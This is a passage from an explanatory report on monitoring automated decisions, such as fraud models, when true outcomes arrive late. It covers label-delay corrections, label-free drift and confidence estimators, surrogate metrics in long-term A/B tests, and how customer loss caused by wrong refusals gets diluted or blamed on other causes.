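The opposite mistake, missing a real rise in fraud, is worse. If the fraud rate doubles to 2% while a backlog at the call centre cuts 30-day reporting to 20%, the chart shows 0.40%. Dividing that by the old reporting rate of 40% gives 1%, so fraud appears unchanged.

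May's reported fraud rate of 0.8% at day 30 could reflect a true rate of 2% with 40% of cases reported, or a true rate of 1% with 80% reported because a new button made reporting faster. Waiting another month helps distinguish the two. If fraud had doubled to 2% and reporting continued at its usual speed, the reported rate would reach 1.40% by day 60, whereas faster reporting alone could never bring it above 1%.

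Reporting speed can also change when the type of fraud changes. For example, thieves might switch from buying expensive electronics to small monthly subscriptions, which cardholders take longer to notice. Solozobov makes the related point that the frauds people report early may not resemble the rest.

### Delayed feedback in machine learning

Label delay affects training as well as monitoring. If a model were trained at the end of June on May's payments, 60% of the frauds in its data would appear as honest payments. Chapelle's *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014) is the usual starting point for correcting this in machine learning. Online advertisers want to predict which clicks will lead to a purchase, but a person may click today and buy next week.

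Chapelle's method fits two models together. One estimates the probability p that a purchase will ever happen, and the other estimates how long it takes. Applied to fraud, the probability that nobody has reported a payment by age a is:

P(no report by age a) = (1 − p) + p × (1 − F(a))

The first term covers honest payments and the second covers frauds that nobody has reported yet. If p is 2% and F(30) is 40%, the total is 0.98 + 0.012 = 0.992. About 1.2% of the unreported payments are therefore fraudulent (0.012 / 0.992), and training accounts for this instead of treating them all as honest. Both p and F can depend on the details of the payment, so the model can learn that some kinds of fraud take longer to be reported.

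Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a purchase in the next hour, if one is still to come, does not depend on how long the advertiser has already waited. Other distributions can be used, but every version has to be fitted to past delays and can be wrong when delays change. No version helps with declined payments, because their labels never arrive.

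### Alarms for changed inputs

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, observe that labels often arrive when the damage is already done. Many operators therefore rely on drift alarms, which need only the model's inputs. According to Solozobov, the most common measure in financial services is the population stability index (PSI). It divides cases into groups and adds up, over all the groups:

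(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the share of payments made by mobile phone rises from 10% to 30%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.20 × ln(3) + (−0.20) × ln(0.70 / 0.90), or about 0.27. Many firms treat a PSI above 0.2 as significant, so this change would raise an alarm even if the model handles phone payments as well as other payments. Solozobov notes that the 0.2 threshold has no theoretical basis or known error rate.

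### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Confidence-based methods are meant to estimate performance itself. Most classifiers attach a probability to each prediction. If these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predictions are correct, the average confidence over a batch estimates the share of correct predictions. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that with perfect calibration this estimate is unbiased and approaches the true accuracy as the batch grows.

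A version called confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) estimates each type of error separately, using only the model's calibrated probabilities and its threshold. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas, which add up the probabilities on each side of the threshold. Suppose a model declines ten payments, each with a 90% probability of fraud, and accepts 990, each with a 1% probability. CBPE estimates nine frauds stopped, one wrong refusal, 9.9 frauds accepted and 980.1 honest payments accepted, for an accuracy of 98.9%.

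The estimate of one wrong refusal assumes that 90% of the declined payments were fraudulent, which the issuer cannot check without outcomes for those payments. If only half were fraudulent, the model made five wrong refusals, but the estimate would still be one.

Calibration also has to hold now, not only when the developers last checked it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) states that average confidence equals accuracy if the scores are calibrated to current traffic.

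Kivimäki and colleagues compared average confidence with more complex estimators on synthetic data, changing the mix of inputs but not how inputs relate to outcomes. Average confidence often did better, but the results were "heavily case-dependent", and in many cases the estimates got worse roughly in proportion to the calibration error. Two of the four researchers work for NannyML, whose open-source monitoring software includes CBPE. The tests show that the method can work when its main assumption roughly holds, but not how often that assumption holds in practice.

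*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports less favourable results on data that changed naturally. The researchers trained one model on Telegram data from January and another on Reddit data from 2019, then applied each to data from later periods. They measured uncertainty as one minus the model's highest predicted probability, averaged over all cases. If the model were perfectly calibrated, this average would equal its error rate.

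| Data | Average uncertainty | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram, January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| Telegram, March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Telegram, May | 24.2% | 34.6% |
| Reddit, 2019 | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| Reddit, 2021 | 26.3% | 31.8% |
| Reddit, 2023 | 26.8% | 34.5% |

Between March and May, the Telegram model's error rate rose by 7 percentage points while its uncertainty fell slightly. On Reddit, uncertainty rose by less than 3 points while the error rate rose by 19. The rank correlation between the two was still high, at 0.90, because it depends only on the order of the periods.

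*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds that performance estimates based on a model's confidence can be especially inaccurate for the less common classes in medical images, and proposes calibrating each class separately. Fraud is also rare, so an issuer's estimates might have the same problem.

### Detecting disagreement between plausible models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which raises an alarm without estimating an error rate. D3M uses the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. These models mostly agree on familiar cases and tend to disagree more on cases where the original model is likely to fail.

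The developers first train a neural network on labelled data, learning a range of plausible weights for its last layer instead of one fixed set. They then draw batches of unlabelled cases from the original setting. For each batch, they sample many alternative sets of predictions, compare each with the model's main predictions and record the highest rate of disagreement. These rates form the normal range. In deployment, they do the same with each new batch and raise an alarm if its rate is higher than, say, 90% of those recorded earlier. If nothing has changed, about one batch in ten should cause a false alarm.

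Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which a change of setting was known to make models worse. They compared it with several other methods, including Detectron (an earlier disagreement method) and a classifier two-sample test, which only checks whether the inputs have changed. The table gives the share of harmful changes each method detected from batches of 50 cases.

| Data | D3M | Detectron | Classifier two-sample test |
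|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Photographs from an old and a new collection | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M's advantage over Detectron is that it does not need the original training data during monitoring, which matters when those data are confidential patient records. It did not clearly detect more changes than Detectron, and its detection rate varied widely on small batches. With 20 heart records, it detected 25% of the changes on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs.

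The researchers also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 remained about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added more patients of other ages to the test data. The model's performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change, as did the other methods.

In all these tests, the new cases looked different from the old ones. The mathematical guarantees for D3M also assume that the rule connecting inputs to outcomes is the same in training and deployment, so they cover a hospital that starts to see older patients, but not one where a new disease makes the same symptoms more dangerous.

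### Proxy monitoring on fraud data

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on a public dataset of 590,540 online payments made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored it over the next five 30-day periods. The monitor tracked changes in the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty. It combined these with the age and completeness of the available labels into one figure meant to show whether the evidence was still good enough to rely on.

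Solozobov then made known changes to the data and counted a detection whenever the figure fell more than 0.05 below its value for the unaltered data.

| Change to the data | Periods in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in inputs and changed labels | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

The result of zero was certain in advance because Solozobov changed only the labels, and the monitor's three signals do not use labels. The experiment illustrates a limit of such monitoring but is not independent evidence for it.

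The perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because the monitor scored a detection in the first period even though the model had not become worse. Solozobov measured the model's performance with F1, which combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its fraud warnings that are correct. In that period F1 was 0.179 with the added noise and 0.178 without it, so the monitor had detected a change in the inputs rather than bad decisions.

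This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it tests only three of the seven kinds of signal it proposes. The other four include complaint rates and estimates from labels that have already arrived. These depend on actual outcomes, so they could respond to changes that the tested signals miss.

### When the inputs look the same

The limit applies to every method that uses only inputs and a fixed model. Let X be the inputs and Y the outcome. Their joint distribution is the product of two parts:

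P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

Without new labels, the operator can observe only P(X) and whatever the model calculates from X. Suppose an issuer receives 1,000 payments in April and 1,000 in May, with exactly the same inputs. Ten of the April payments are fraudulent, but 50 of the May payments are, because thieves have learned to imitate ordinary purchases. The model gives the same scores in both months, so average confidence doesn't change and the PSI is zero. D3M would find the same disagreement, apart from random variation in its sampling. Any formula that uses only these observations and gives the right error rate for April must therefore give the wrong one for May, and so must any combination of such formulas.

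In practice, a new kind of fraud often involves some unusual amounts, shops or devices, which a label-free monitor may detect. But an issuer should not rely on detecting it this way, because fraudsters have a strong reason to make their payments look ordinary.

The correction for label delay does not have this blind spot, because fraud reports depend on what happened. In the earlier example, the 40% of reports that arrived within 30 days were enough to show that fraud had doubled. For accepted card payments, early reports are a better guide to this kind of change than any label-free method, provided reporting speed is stable. A lender sees almost no defaults within 30 days, so it has a greater need for label-free estimates but fewer outcomes to check them against.

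An operator can also pay to get some labels early. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that requests true labels when its estimate becomes too uncertain, starting with the cases that contribute most to the uncertainty. Requesting labels is sensible because, as the researchers show, the estimate's error may grow in proportion to time. But between requests, the method works from the original labels and the new inputs, so if only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, its uncertainty may not rise and it may never request labels.

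### Late demographic data

To check whether a system treats groups equally, an organisation has to know who belongs to each group, and that information can also arrive late. Suppose an insurer denies 10% of claims from group A and 16% from group B, with 1,000 claimants in each. It can identify only 500 of the group B claimants at first, 50 of whom were denied. Months later it identifies the other 500, 110 of whom were denied. An early check shows a 10% denial rate in both groups, and the gap of 6 percentage points appears only when the records are complete.

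*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in American primary care, using data on 5.3 million adults whose race or ethnicity was eventually recorded. For 73% of them this information arrived late, and for over half the delay was at least 60 days. Patients with late data tended to be older and less healthy, so leaving them out made the group look healthier than it was.

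Researchers reconstructed what an analyst would have seen right after the first quarter of 2018, when race was available for only 59% of 1.8 million patients. They kept the health outcomes fixed and added the missing race data as it arrived. Across six health measures, the early rates for racial groups were wrong by 2.15 percentage points on average.

Such errors don't always distort comparisons between groups. The early figures understated the use of a common diabetes blood test by 5.6 points among Hispanic patients and 5.3 points among White patients, so the gap between them barely changed. But in Arkansas, an early check would have found almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients. Three years later, the data for the same quarter showed a gap of more than 5 points. For individual medical practices, 13% of the early estimates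 were off by more than 10 points.

Gosciak and colleagues also tried estimating each patient's race from their name and address. This reduced the average error in the rates for all six measures, but significantly reduced the error in the gaps between groups for only three.

The study excludes patients whose race was never recorded. It also dates the information from its arrival in a national registry, which may be later than when the patient gave it to a doctor. Its results therefore better reflect what an outside auditor would see than what the practice knew. The study examined patients' health and care, not automated decisions, but a lender or insurer that receives demographic data late could make the same mistake when comparing refusals. The researchers recommend recalculating past comparisons as the records fill in, and warn that an organisation could, deliberately or not, get a more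 favourable audit because of the delay.

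## Short-term measures that rise while long-term results fall

An organisation that cannot wait for the final result can base its decisions on a proxy measure. Online platforms routinely do this in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version of a page or ranking algorithm. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically for between three days and three months, but they judge their business by the quarter or the year. They can't run every test for that long, so they measure clicks, visits or revenue for a week or two and extrapolate.

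Similarly, an insurer may track how fast its reviewers work, and a support department may track the share of requests it closes, because both figures are available every day.

### How a good predictor can point the wrong way

Suppose a card issuer wants its customers to stay longer. Its records show that customers who open its app one more time per week stay half a month longer on average, so it adopts app visits as a proxy. It then starts to hold more payments until the customer confirms them in the app. Let S be the resulting change in weekly visits and Y the change in how many months the average customer stays. Even if each extra visit does some good, the held payments annoy people, which directly shortens the average stay by a month:

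Y = 0.5 × S − 1

Visits rise by 1. The issuer forecasts a gain of half a month, but the direct harm is one month, so the true result is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, a loss of half a month. If the direct harm had been only 0.2 months, the forecast would have been too high but would have had the right sign.

The correlation in the records was real, but it came from a period when nobody was raising visits by holding payments. More data from that period would not have revealed the problem.

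The example also assumes that extra visits cause customers to stay. Loyal customers may just open the app more often, in which case increasing visits doesn't make customers stay longer, and the average stay falls by a full month. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a proxy improves while the result it stands for gets worse.

### A bug that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for its share of all searches and its revenue per search, and the bug looked like a great success on the measures closest to those goals.

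Users searched again because the first results had not helped them, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the results beside them. Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly total into three parts:

searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session

A session ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose a user normally has 10 sessions a month with 2 searches in each, or 20 searches in total. If poor results reduce the number of sessions to 9 but raise the searches in each to 2.5, total searches rise by 12.5% to 22.5, even though the user comes back less often.

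Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the key measure, since satisfied people return. They don't use the number of users, because an experiment's design fixes how many people are in each group. In *Introduction and Motivation*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu write that Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures when it evaluates a change.

The 2012 paper does not give the length of the test, and it argues but does not measure that users would eventually have left. Sigerson and colleagues cite better evidence from a 2013 paper by Song and colleagues, in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users put more effort into their searches but gradually came back less often.

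### How Google's users learned to ignore ads

A search company that shows 10% more ads usually gets more ad clicks right away. Suppose people click on each ad 4% less often at first, so total clicks rise by 5.6% (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). If users learn over the next few months that the ads are seldom worth their time, and the click rate falls by another 8%, total clicks end up 2.8% lower than at the start (1.056 × 0.92 = 0.972).

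Google's researchers call this learned habit ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running an A/B test for longer was not enough to measure it. The immediate effect of a change is often much larger than the learned effect, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the system, so even small variations can hide the slow change in users' habits.

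To solve this, the researchers gave both groups the same ads after the test ended. If people who had seen more ads for three months still clicked less than the others, the difference had to come from what they had learned. But this method produces no result until the test ends. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the new version to a fresh random sample of users each day, drawn from a pool that almost always saw the old one. Each day, they could compare people who had seen the new version for weeks with people who were seeing it for the first time.

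Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads this way. In each case, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first, then more slowly towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads users had seen or clicked on.

Hohnhold and colleagues identified users by browser cookies, and people who keep their cookies for months may be unusual. The researchers reply that such a bias would not explain why ad quality predicted the changes. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and the researchers report that both users and the business benefited.

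### Pandora's 21-month experiment

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much longer test at the music service Pandora. The test ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and covered almost 35 million listeners. Nine groups, each with 1% of Pandora's listeners, heard different numbers of ads on their phones. Each group had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, and its breaks had one ad, two ads, or alternately one and two. Another 10% of listeners were a control group that heard the usual ads. Everyone stayed in the same group throughout.

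| Group | Ads heard per hour | Hours listened in the final month (control = 100) | Days active in the final month (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ads | 2.7 | 101.8 | 101.7 |
| Control | 3.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Most ads | 5.0 | 97.1 | 97.4 |

Across all the groups, one additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect grew for a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A test of one or two months would have shown a loss of roughly 0.7%, about a third of the full effect.

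The short test would have correctly shown that more ads reduce listening, since listening fell from the start, but it could still have led to the wrong decision. If the revenue from an extra ad were worth as much to Pandora as 1.5% of listening, adding it would have looked worthwhile in the short test but not in the long one.

Only about 18% of the decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people who listened on fewer days (42%) or stopped altogether (40%). A dashboard that tracked hours per active day would have missed most of the harm, because that average counts only the days when people listen.

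More ads also led some listeners to pay for the ad-free version. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by about 0.14 percentage points and lowered the share of people still listening by 0.34 points. The researchers' agreement with Pandora did not allow them to publish a full cost-benefit analysis, so the experiment does not establish whether more ads reduced profit.

In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) again found that listening took over a year to settle. Subscriptions settled in less than six months, so the right length for a test depends on which result the company wants to measure.

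### Combining early measures in a surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one forecast of the long-term result. The issuer from the earlier example could do this in three steps.

It would start with older customers whose full history it knows and fit a model that predicts how long they stayed. The model might be:

months = 20 + 0.5 × weekly app visits − 2 × abandoned payments per month

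Next, it would apply this formula to everyone in its new experiment, using early measures from the first few weeks. Suppose the group whose payments it holds more often averages 4 visits a week and 1 abandoned payment a month, while the control group averages 3 visits and 0.5 abandoned payments. The average forecasts are 20 months for the first group (20 + 2 − 2) and 20.5 for the control group (20 + 1.5 − 1). Finally, it would subtract the control group's average from the first group's, which gives −0.5 months. This matches the true effect, unlike the estimate from visits alone, because abandoned payments reflect customers' annoyance.

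In general, the index is μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], the expected late result Y for someone with early measures S and background characteristics X. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions under which the difference in the average index equals the true effect:

- Chance alone decides who gets the change, at least among people with the same background.
- Once S and X are known, whether a person got the change provides no further information about Y. This is the surrogacy condition.
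- The relation between S, X and Y is the same in the old data as in the experiment.

Surrogacy requires that the early measures capture the whole effect on the long-term result. If some customers whose payments are held while people queue behind them decide to leave when their card expires, but behave as usual until then, the index will miss their departure. Adding more early measures makes such omissions less likely.

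But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the early measures. An unrecorded factor, such as how much a customer likes the bank, may increase both app visits and length of stay. The model then attributes some of that factor's effect to visits, so the index overestimates the benefit of increasing them.

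Sigerson and colleagues also point out that a permanent change, such as a new algorithm, continues to affect people after the experiment ends, which violates the classical surrogacy assumption. In a system that refuses payments, for example, a customer's measures from the first month cannot reflect a wrong refusal in the tenth.

### How the forecasts compare with real results

In an earlier version of their paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) tested the index on a job training experiment in California. They found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error, a measure of chance variation in the estimate, was 35% smaller than when they used the nine-year data.

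*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with actual revenue over 18 months. With at least one month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. The researchers also tried choosing whom to treat using only one to six months of revenue, but this did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

The most useful test for everyday decisions is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), from Netflix. It found that launch decisions based on the surrogate index after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of experiments. However, only 79% of the changes the index would have approved had a statistically significant benefit at two months, and it would have approved only 65% of all the changes that had such a benefit.

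These figures are compatible because most changes achieve little. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes have a significant benefit at two months. A manager who followed the index would approve about 82 changes, including 65 of those 100. That makes 17 wrong approvals and 35 wrong rejections, an error rate of about 5%, but a manager who rejected everything would be wrong only 10% of the time. The Netflix test also treated two months as the long run, and at Pandora a test of that length would have found only a third of the eventual effect.

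Participants in the 2026 workshop largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. Reversals were more common in some pricing experiments, in games that push players hard to spend money, and in changes to content quality. Sigerson and colleagues give several examples involving content quality.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality signals to rank posts | After one month, activity was higher on most measures | After two years, activity was lower |
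| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was 0.5% lower | After three months, watch time was higher |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher |

In the YouTube and notification cases, a company that trusted the early result would have abandoned a change that worked.

The participants' consensus that reversals are rare deserves some weight, because they have seen many experiments that their companies never published. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also tend to stop experiments that look bad and continue those that look promising, so they have fewer chances to check negative forecasts. Most of these experiments concern what a platform shows people, not whether an institution refuses them. A stricter fraud threshold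 resembles the exceptions in that it saves money immediately and makes the service worse for some honest customers.

### When a proxy is safe to use

The workshop participants found it hard to beat the simplest proxy, an early reading of the long-term measure itself. A company that cares about how many people will use its service each day six months from now can start with the current number. This works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products, and for revenue when it can rise at the expense of engagement, as it did with Bing's bug.

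Even a good early measurement may need to be scaled up to estimate the long-term effect. Participants reported that on social media, a change to the ranking of posts takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect follows the kind of curve Google found, only about 15% of it has appeared by day seven.

Past experiments provide the most direct check. The company takes experiments that ran long enough to show the final result, applies its rule to the early data alone, and counts how often the decision would have been right. It should also count the harmful changes the rule would have approved, since a rule can be right in most cases and still approve some of them. A few long experiments are enough to expose a poor proxy, but building an index entirely from experiments requires at least as many experiments as the index has components.

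Correlating early and late effects across past experiments, a common way to check whether a short-term measure predicts a long-term one, gives false reassurance. Suppose a company repeatedly divides its users at random into two groups and treats both the same. Sometimes one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, who click more this week and are also more likely to be around next year. Early and late differences will therefore be correlated across these splits, even though the company changed nothing. One solution is to divide the users in each real experiment into two random halves and measure the early effect in one and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance imbalance can't influence both.

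The past experiments also have to resemble the new one. A proxy that worked for changes to notifications may be misleading when the company changes its ranking algorithm. It can fail for notifications too once staff start trying to raise it. One participant described a company that finds that users active on day seven tend to be active on day 60. If it responds by sending everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day seven will rise but will no longer predict who stays.

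## How customer loss caused by wrong decisions is put down to other causes

An issuer that distrusts short-term proxies can measure the long-term result directly by counting the customers who leave. But the attrition rate is an average over all customers, so it barely changes when a harm affects only a few of them, even if many of those few leave.

### One thousand departures among a million customers

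A hypothetical card issuer has 1,000,000 customers and loses 10% of them in an ordinary year. This year its fraud system wrongly declines payments by 20,000 customers, and 15% of them leave.

| Group | Customers | Share who leave | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly declined | 20,000 | 15% | 3,000 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 10% | 98,000 |
| All customers | 1,000,000 | 10.1% | 101,000 |

Without the wrong refusals, 2,000 of the 20,000 would have left anyway, so the system cost the issuer 1,000 customers. The refusals made the affected customers half as likely again to leave, but total attrition rose only from 10.0% to 10.1%. Dilution is this shrinking of a large effect on a few people when an organisation averages it over everyone:

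change in the total = share of customers affected × effect on those affected

Here that is 2% × 5 percentage points = 0.1 points.

Changes in prices and competitors can hide the rise in yearly departures. If they usually move attrition by half a percentage point from one year to the next, that is 5,000 customers in a million, five times the 1,000 the system drove away. Random variation alone would not hide the yearly rise, because the standard error of the yearly total is only about 300. But it is enough to hide the harm on a monthly chart, where the extra departures come to about 83 a month and the standard error of a monthly total of 8,300 is about 90.

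If the system has wrongly declined customers at the same rate for years, attrition doesn't rise. Managers have always seen 10.1% attrition and consider it normal.

The same 1,000 departures are obvious in a narrower comparison. Suppose the issuer compares the 20,000 wrongly declined customers with 20,000 similar customers who had no payment declined. It finds 3,000 departures in one group and 2,000 in the other. The standard error of the difference is

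√(20,000 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 20,000 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 66

so the gap is about 15 standard errors, far too large to be chance.

The loss may also be large enough to change a decision. If each lost customer would have brought in $400 of future profit, the issuer loses $400,000, or $20 for each customer it wrongly declined. The stricter fraud threshold in an earlier example was worthwhile only if each extra wrong refusal cost less than $12.50, so at $20 it would lose money.

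### Finding the right people to compare

To make this comparison, the issuer must know which customers it wrongly declined, but a declined payment leaves no record of whether it was fraudulent. If the issuer instead uses everyone who had a payment declined, the effect is diluted again, though less than before. Suppose the system also correctly declined payments on another 20,000 customers' cards because thieves were using them, and these customers leave at the usual 10% rate. Then 12.5% of the combined group leaves, and the effect appears to be half its true size.

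Estimates of how many declined orders are legitimate vary widely. Riskified's *How Consumers Respond To False Declines* states that 66% of the orders merchants decline for fear of fraud are legitimate. The same article cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of merchants put the share below 5%. Riskified sells fraud screening to merchants, so it benefits from a high figure. Merchants seldom have a way to check their own estimates.

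The issuer also needs to compare the wrongly declined customers with customers who would have left at the same rate if no payments had been wrongly declined. People who use their cards a lot have more chances to be declined. According to FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders*, about 75% of the value of wrongly declined payments came from the highest-spending fifth of accounts. FICO sells fraud-scoring software, but the figure is plausible because 70% of all spending came from the same accounts.

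Heavy users may also be more loyal. Suppose 7% of them normally leave, and a wrong refusal raises this to 12%. If the issuer compares that with the 10% rate for average customers, it measures an effect of 2 percentage points instead of 5 and finds only 400 of the 1,000 customers it lost to wrong refusals. The comparison can also overstate the loss. A customer who is moving abroad may make unusual foreign payments, which the system declines, and then close her account because she has moved. A careless comparison would attribute her departure to the refusal.

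### How a departure acquires another cause

Most customers who leave because of a declined payment do not leave that day. Suppose the 1,000 extra departures are spread evenly over the following year. An analyst who checks the 30 days before each departure will connect only about 80 of them to a declined payment. For the rest, the most recent event might be the letter about next year's annual fee. The fee may have prompted the customer to close her account, even though she would have paid it if the card had worked.

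Closed accounts are an incomplete measure of customer loss because some customers move their money to another bank but keep the old account open. Moneywise reports that in a 2026 study by J.D. Power, a consumer research company, 20% of American retail bank customers were gradually moving money to another bank, up from 17% a year earlier. According to Consumer NZ, New Zealand's four largest banks told the competition authority that customers tend to use several banks instead of switching completely. Neither source connects this behaviour to refusals.

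Most of the lost spending may not show up in the attrition rate. Suppose the hypothetical issuer's customers spend an average of $10,000 a year on their cards. The 1,000 extra closures then reduce yearly spending by $10 million. If another 2,000 wrongly declined customers keep their accounts but move 80% of their spending to a different card, the issuer loses a further $16 million in yearly spending, but its attrition rate does not change.

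### What people say when they leave

Asking customers why they left may not reveal a wrong decision, because many exit surveys offer a short list of reasons, such as price, service or moving house, and few include a refused payment. Without that option, a customer who left after a wrong refusal has to choose "service", "other" or another reason that is only partly true.

A better exit form would help less than one might expect. Of the 101,000 customers who left the invented issuer, only 3,000 had a wrongly declined payment. Even if the form listed that reason and all 3,000 ticked it, it would make up about 3% of the answers, and 2,000 of those customers would have left anyway.

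The ranking of reasons also varies between surveys. Colgate and Hedge (2001) surveyed 694 bank customers in Australia and New Zealand by post for *An investigation into the switching process in retail banking services*. They grouped the reasons for switching into pricing, service failures and denied services, and found that pricing mattered most. In Consumer NZ's 2024 survey, poor customer service came first at 35%, and high fees were at 21%. Price is therefore a real reason for many departures, and not everyone who mentions it is hiding another one. Colgate and Hedge also found that customers complained more about service failures than about prices before leaving, so the complaints a bank receives may be a poor guide to why people leave.

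Researchers have tested stated reasons for leaving more directly on employees who resign. *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints* (König, Richter and Isak) reviews this work, including a 1969 study by Lefkowitz and Katz in which the reasons people gave in exit interviews agreed only weakly with those they gave in later questionnaires. The employees seemed to have withheld opinions and chosen socially acceptable explanations. An employee may need a reference from her former manager. A bank customer has little reason to be tactful, but she also has little reason to think hard about a form she fills in when she leaves.

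Honest answers can also mislead. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* (1981) compared exit interviews at a hospital with a study that followed nurses over time, including those who stayed. It concluded that the interviews alone gave an oversimplified and misleading account of why nurses left, because they included no nurses who had stayed. If 50% of an issuer's departing customers say its rates are too high, but 50% of those who stay would say the same, the complaint doesn't explain who leaves. Among the invented issuer's customers, 3.0% of those who left had a wrongly declined payment, against 1.9% of those who stayed. An exit survey can produce only the first figure, which wouldn't seem alarming by itself.

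### Separate teams for fraud and retention

A large issuer may have one team for fraud losses and another for keeping customers. Suppose a stricter threshold saves the invented issuer $300,000 a year in fraud but drives away the 1,000 customers, who were worth $400,000. The fraud team reports the saving. The retention team sees attrition of 10.1%, reads "price" on the exit forms, and cuts the annual fee by $1 for everybody. The fee cut costs about $900,000 a year, more than twice the value of the lost customers, and does not stop the wrong refusals.

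Customer loss can be put down to the wrong cause without anyone being careless. The fraud team has no target for attrition, and the retention team may never have seen the list of declined payments. The merchant knows even less. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, reports that in most cases it is impossible to tell whether the merchant, the bank or a technical problem caused a payment to fail. A merchant that loses a customer after a card issuer wrongly declines a payment might reasonably blame its own checkout page.

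Some evidence suggests that real banks do not connect these records. Vamsi Kanuri, a marketing professor at Notre Dame who studies bank customers after fraud, told Banking Dive about an executive whose board asked what the bank gained from its spending on fraud. The executive could offer only a "gut" belief that the spending helped regain customers' trust. This is one anecdote, and it concerns fraud the bank failed to stop. But the bank that worked with Kanuri already had records of both fraud reports and account closures, and it learned how they were related when outside researchers combined them.

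### Late Uber trips

A well-known estimate of how a bad experience affects later spending comes from Uber. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports that riders who had a late trip later spent 5–10% less than they otherwise would have. Three of the paper's four authors were economists at Uber, including its chief economist at the time.

When someone orders a car, the app estimates when they will reach their destination. The researchers matched each rider who arrived much later than estimated with a statistically identical rider who took an identical trip and arrived on time. They used the difference in the riders' later spending to estimate the effect of arriving late. Quartz's *Economists figured out the best way for Uber to say sorry* specifies that the figure refers to trips more than five minutes late.

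If one rider in 20 has such a trip, total spending falls by only 0.25–0.5% (5% of riders × 5–10%), which a change in fares or the weather could easily hide.

There are reasons for some caution about the estimate. The paper gives no table for it, makes the results available only "upon request", and does not state how long the researchers followed these riders. Matching also cannot correct for anything Uber did not record. For example, growing congestion on a rider's usual route could both make her late and lead her to take the train.

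The figure did not come from the randomised experiment the paper is known for. That experiment tested apologies, and because every rider in it had had a late trip, it could not measure the harm done by lateness. It covered 1.5 million riders in six of Uber's largest markets in 2017. Their trips were among the latest 5% in their city, generally at least 10 to 15 minutes late. Riders were split into eight groups, which received either no apology or one of three differently worded ones, each with or without a $5 coupon. The researchers followed them for 84 days.

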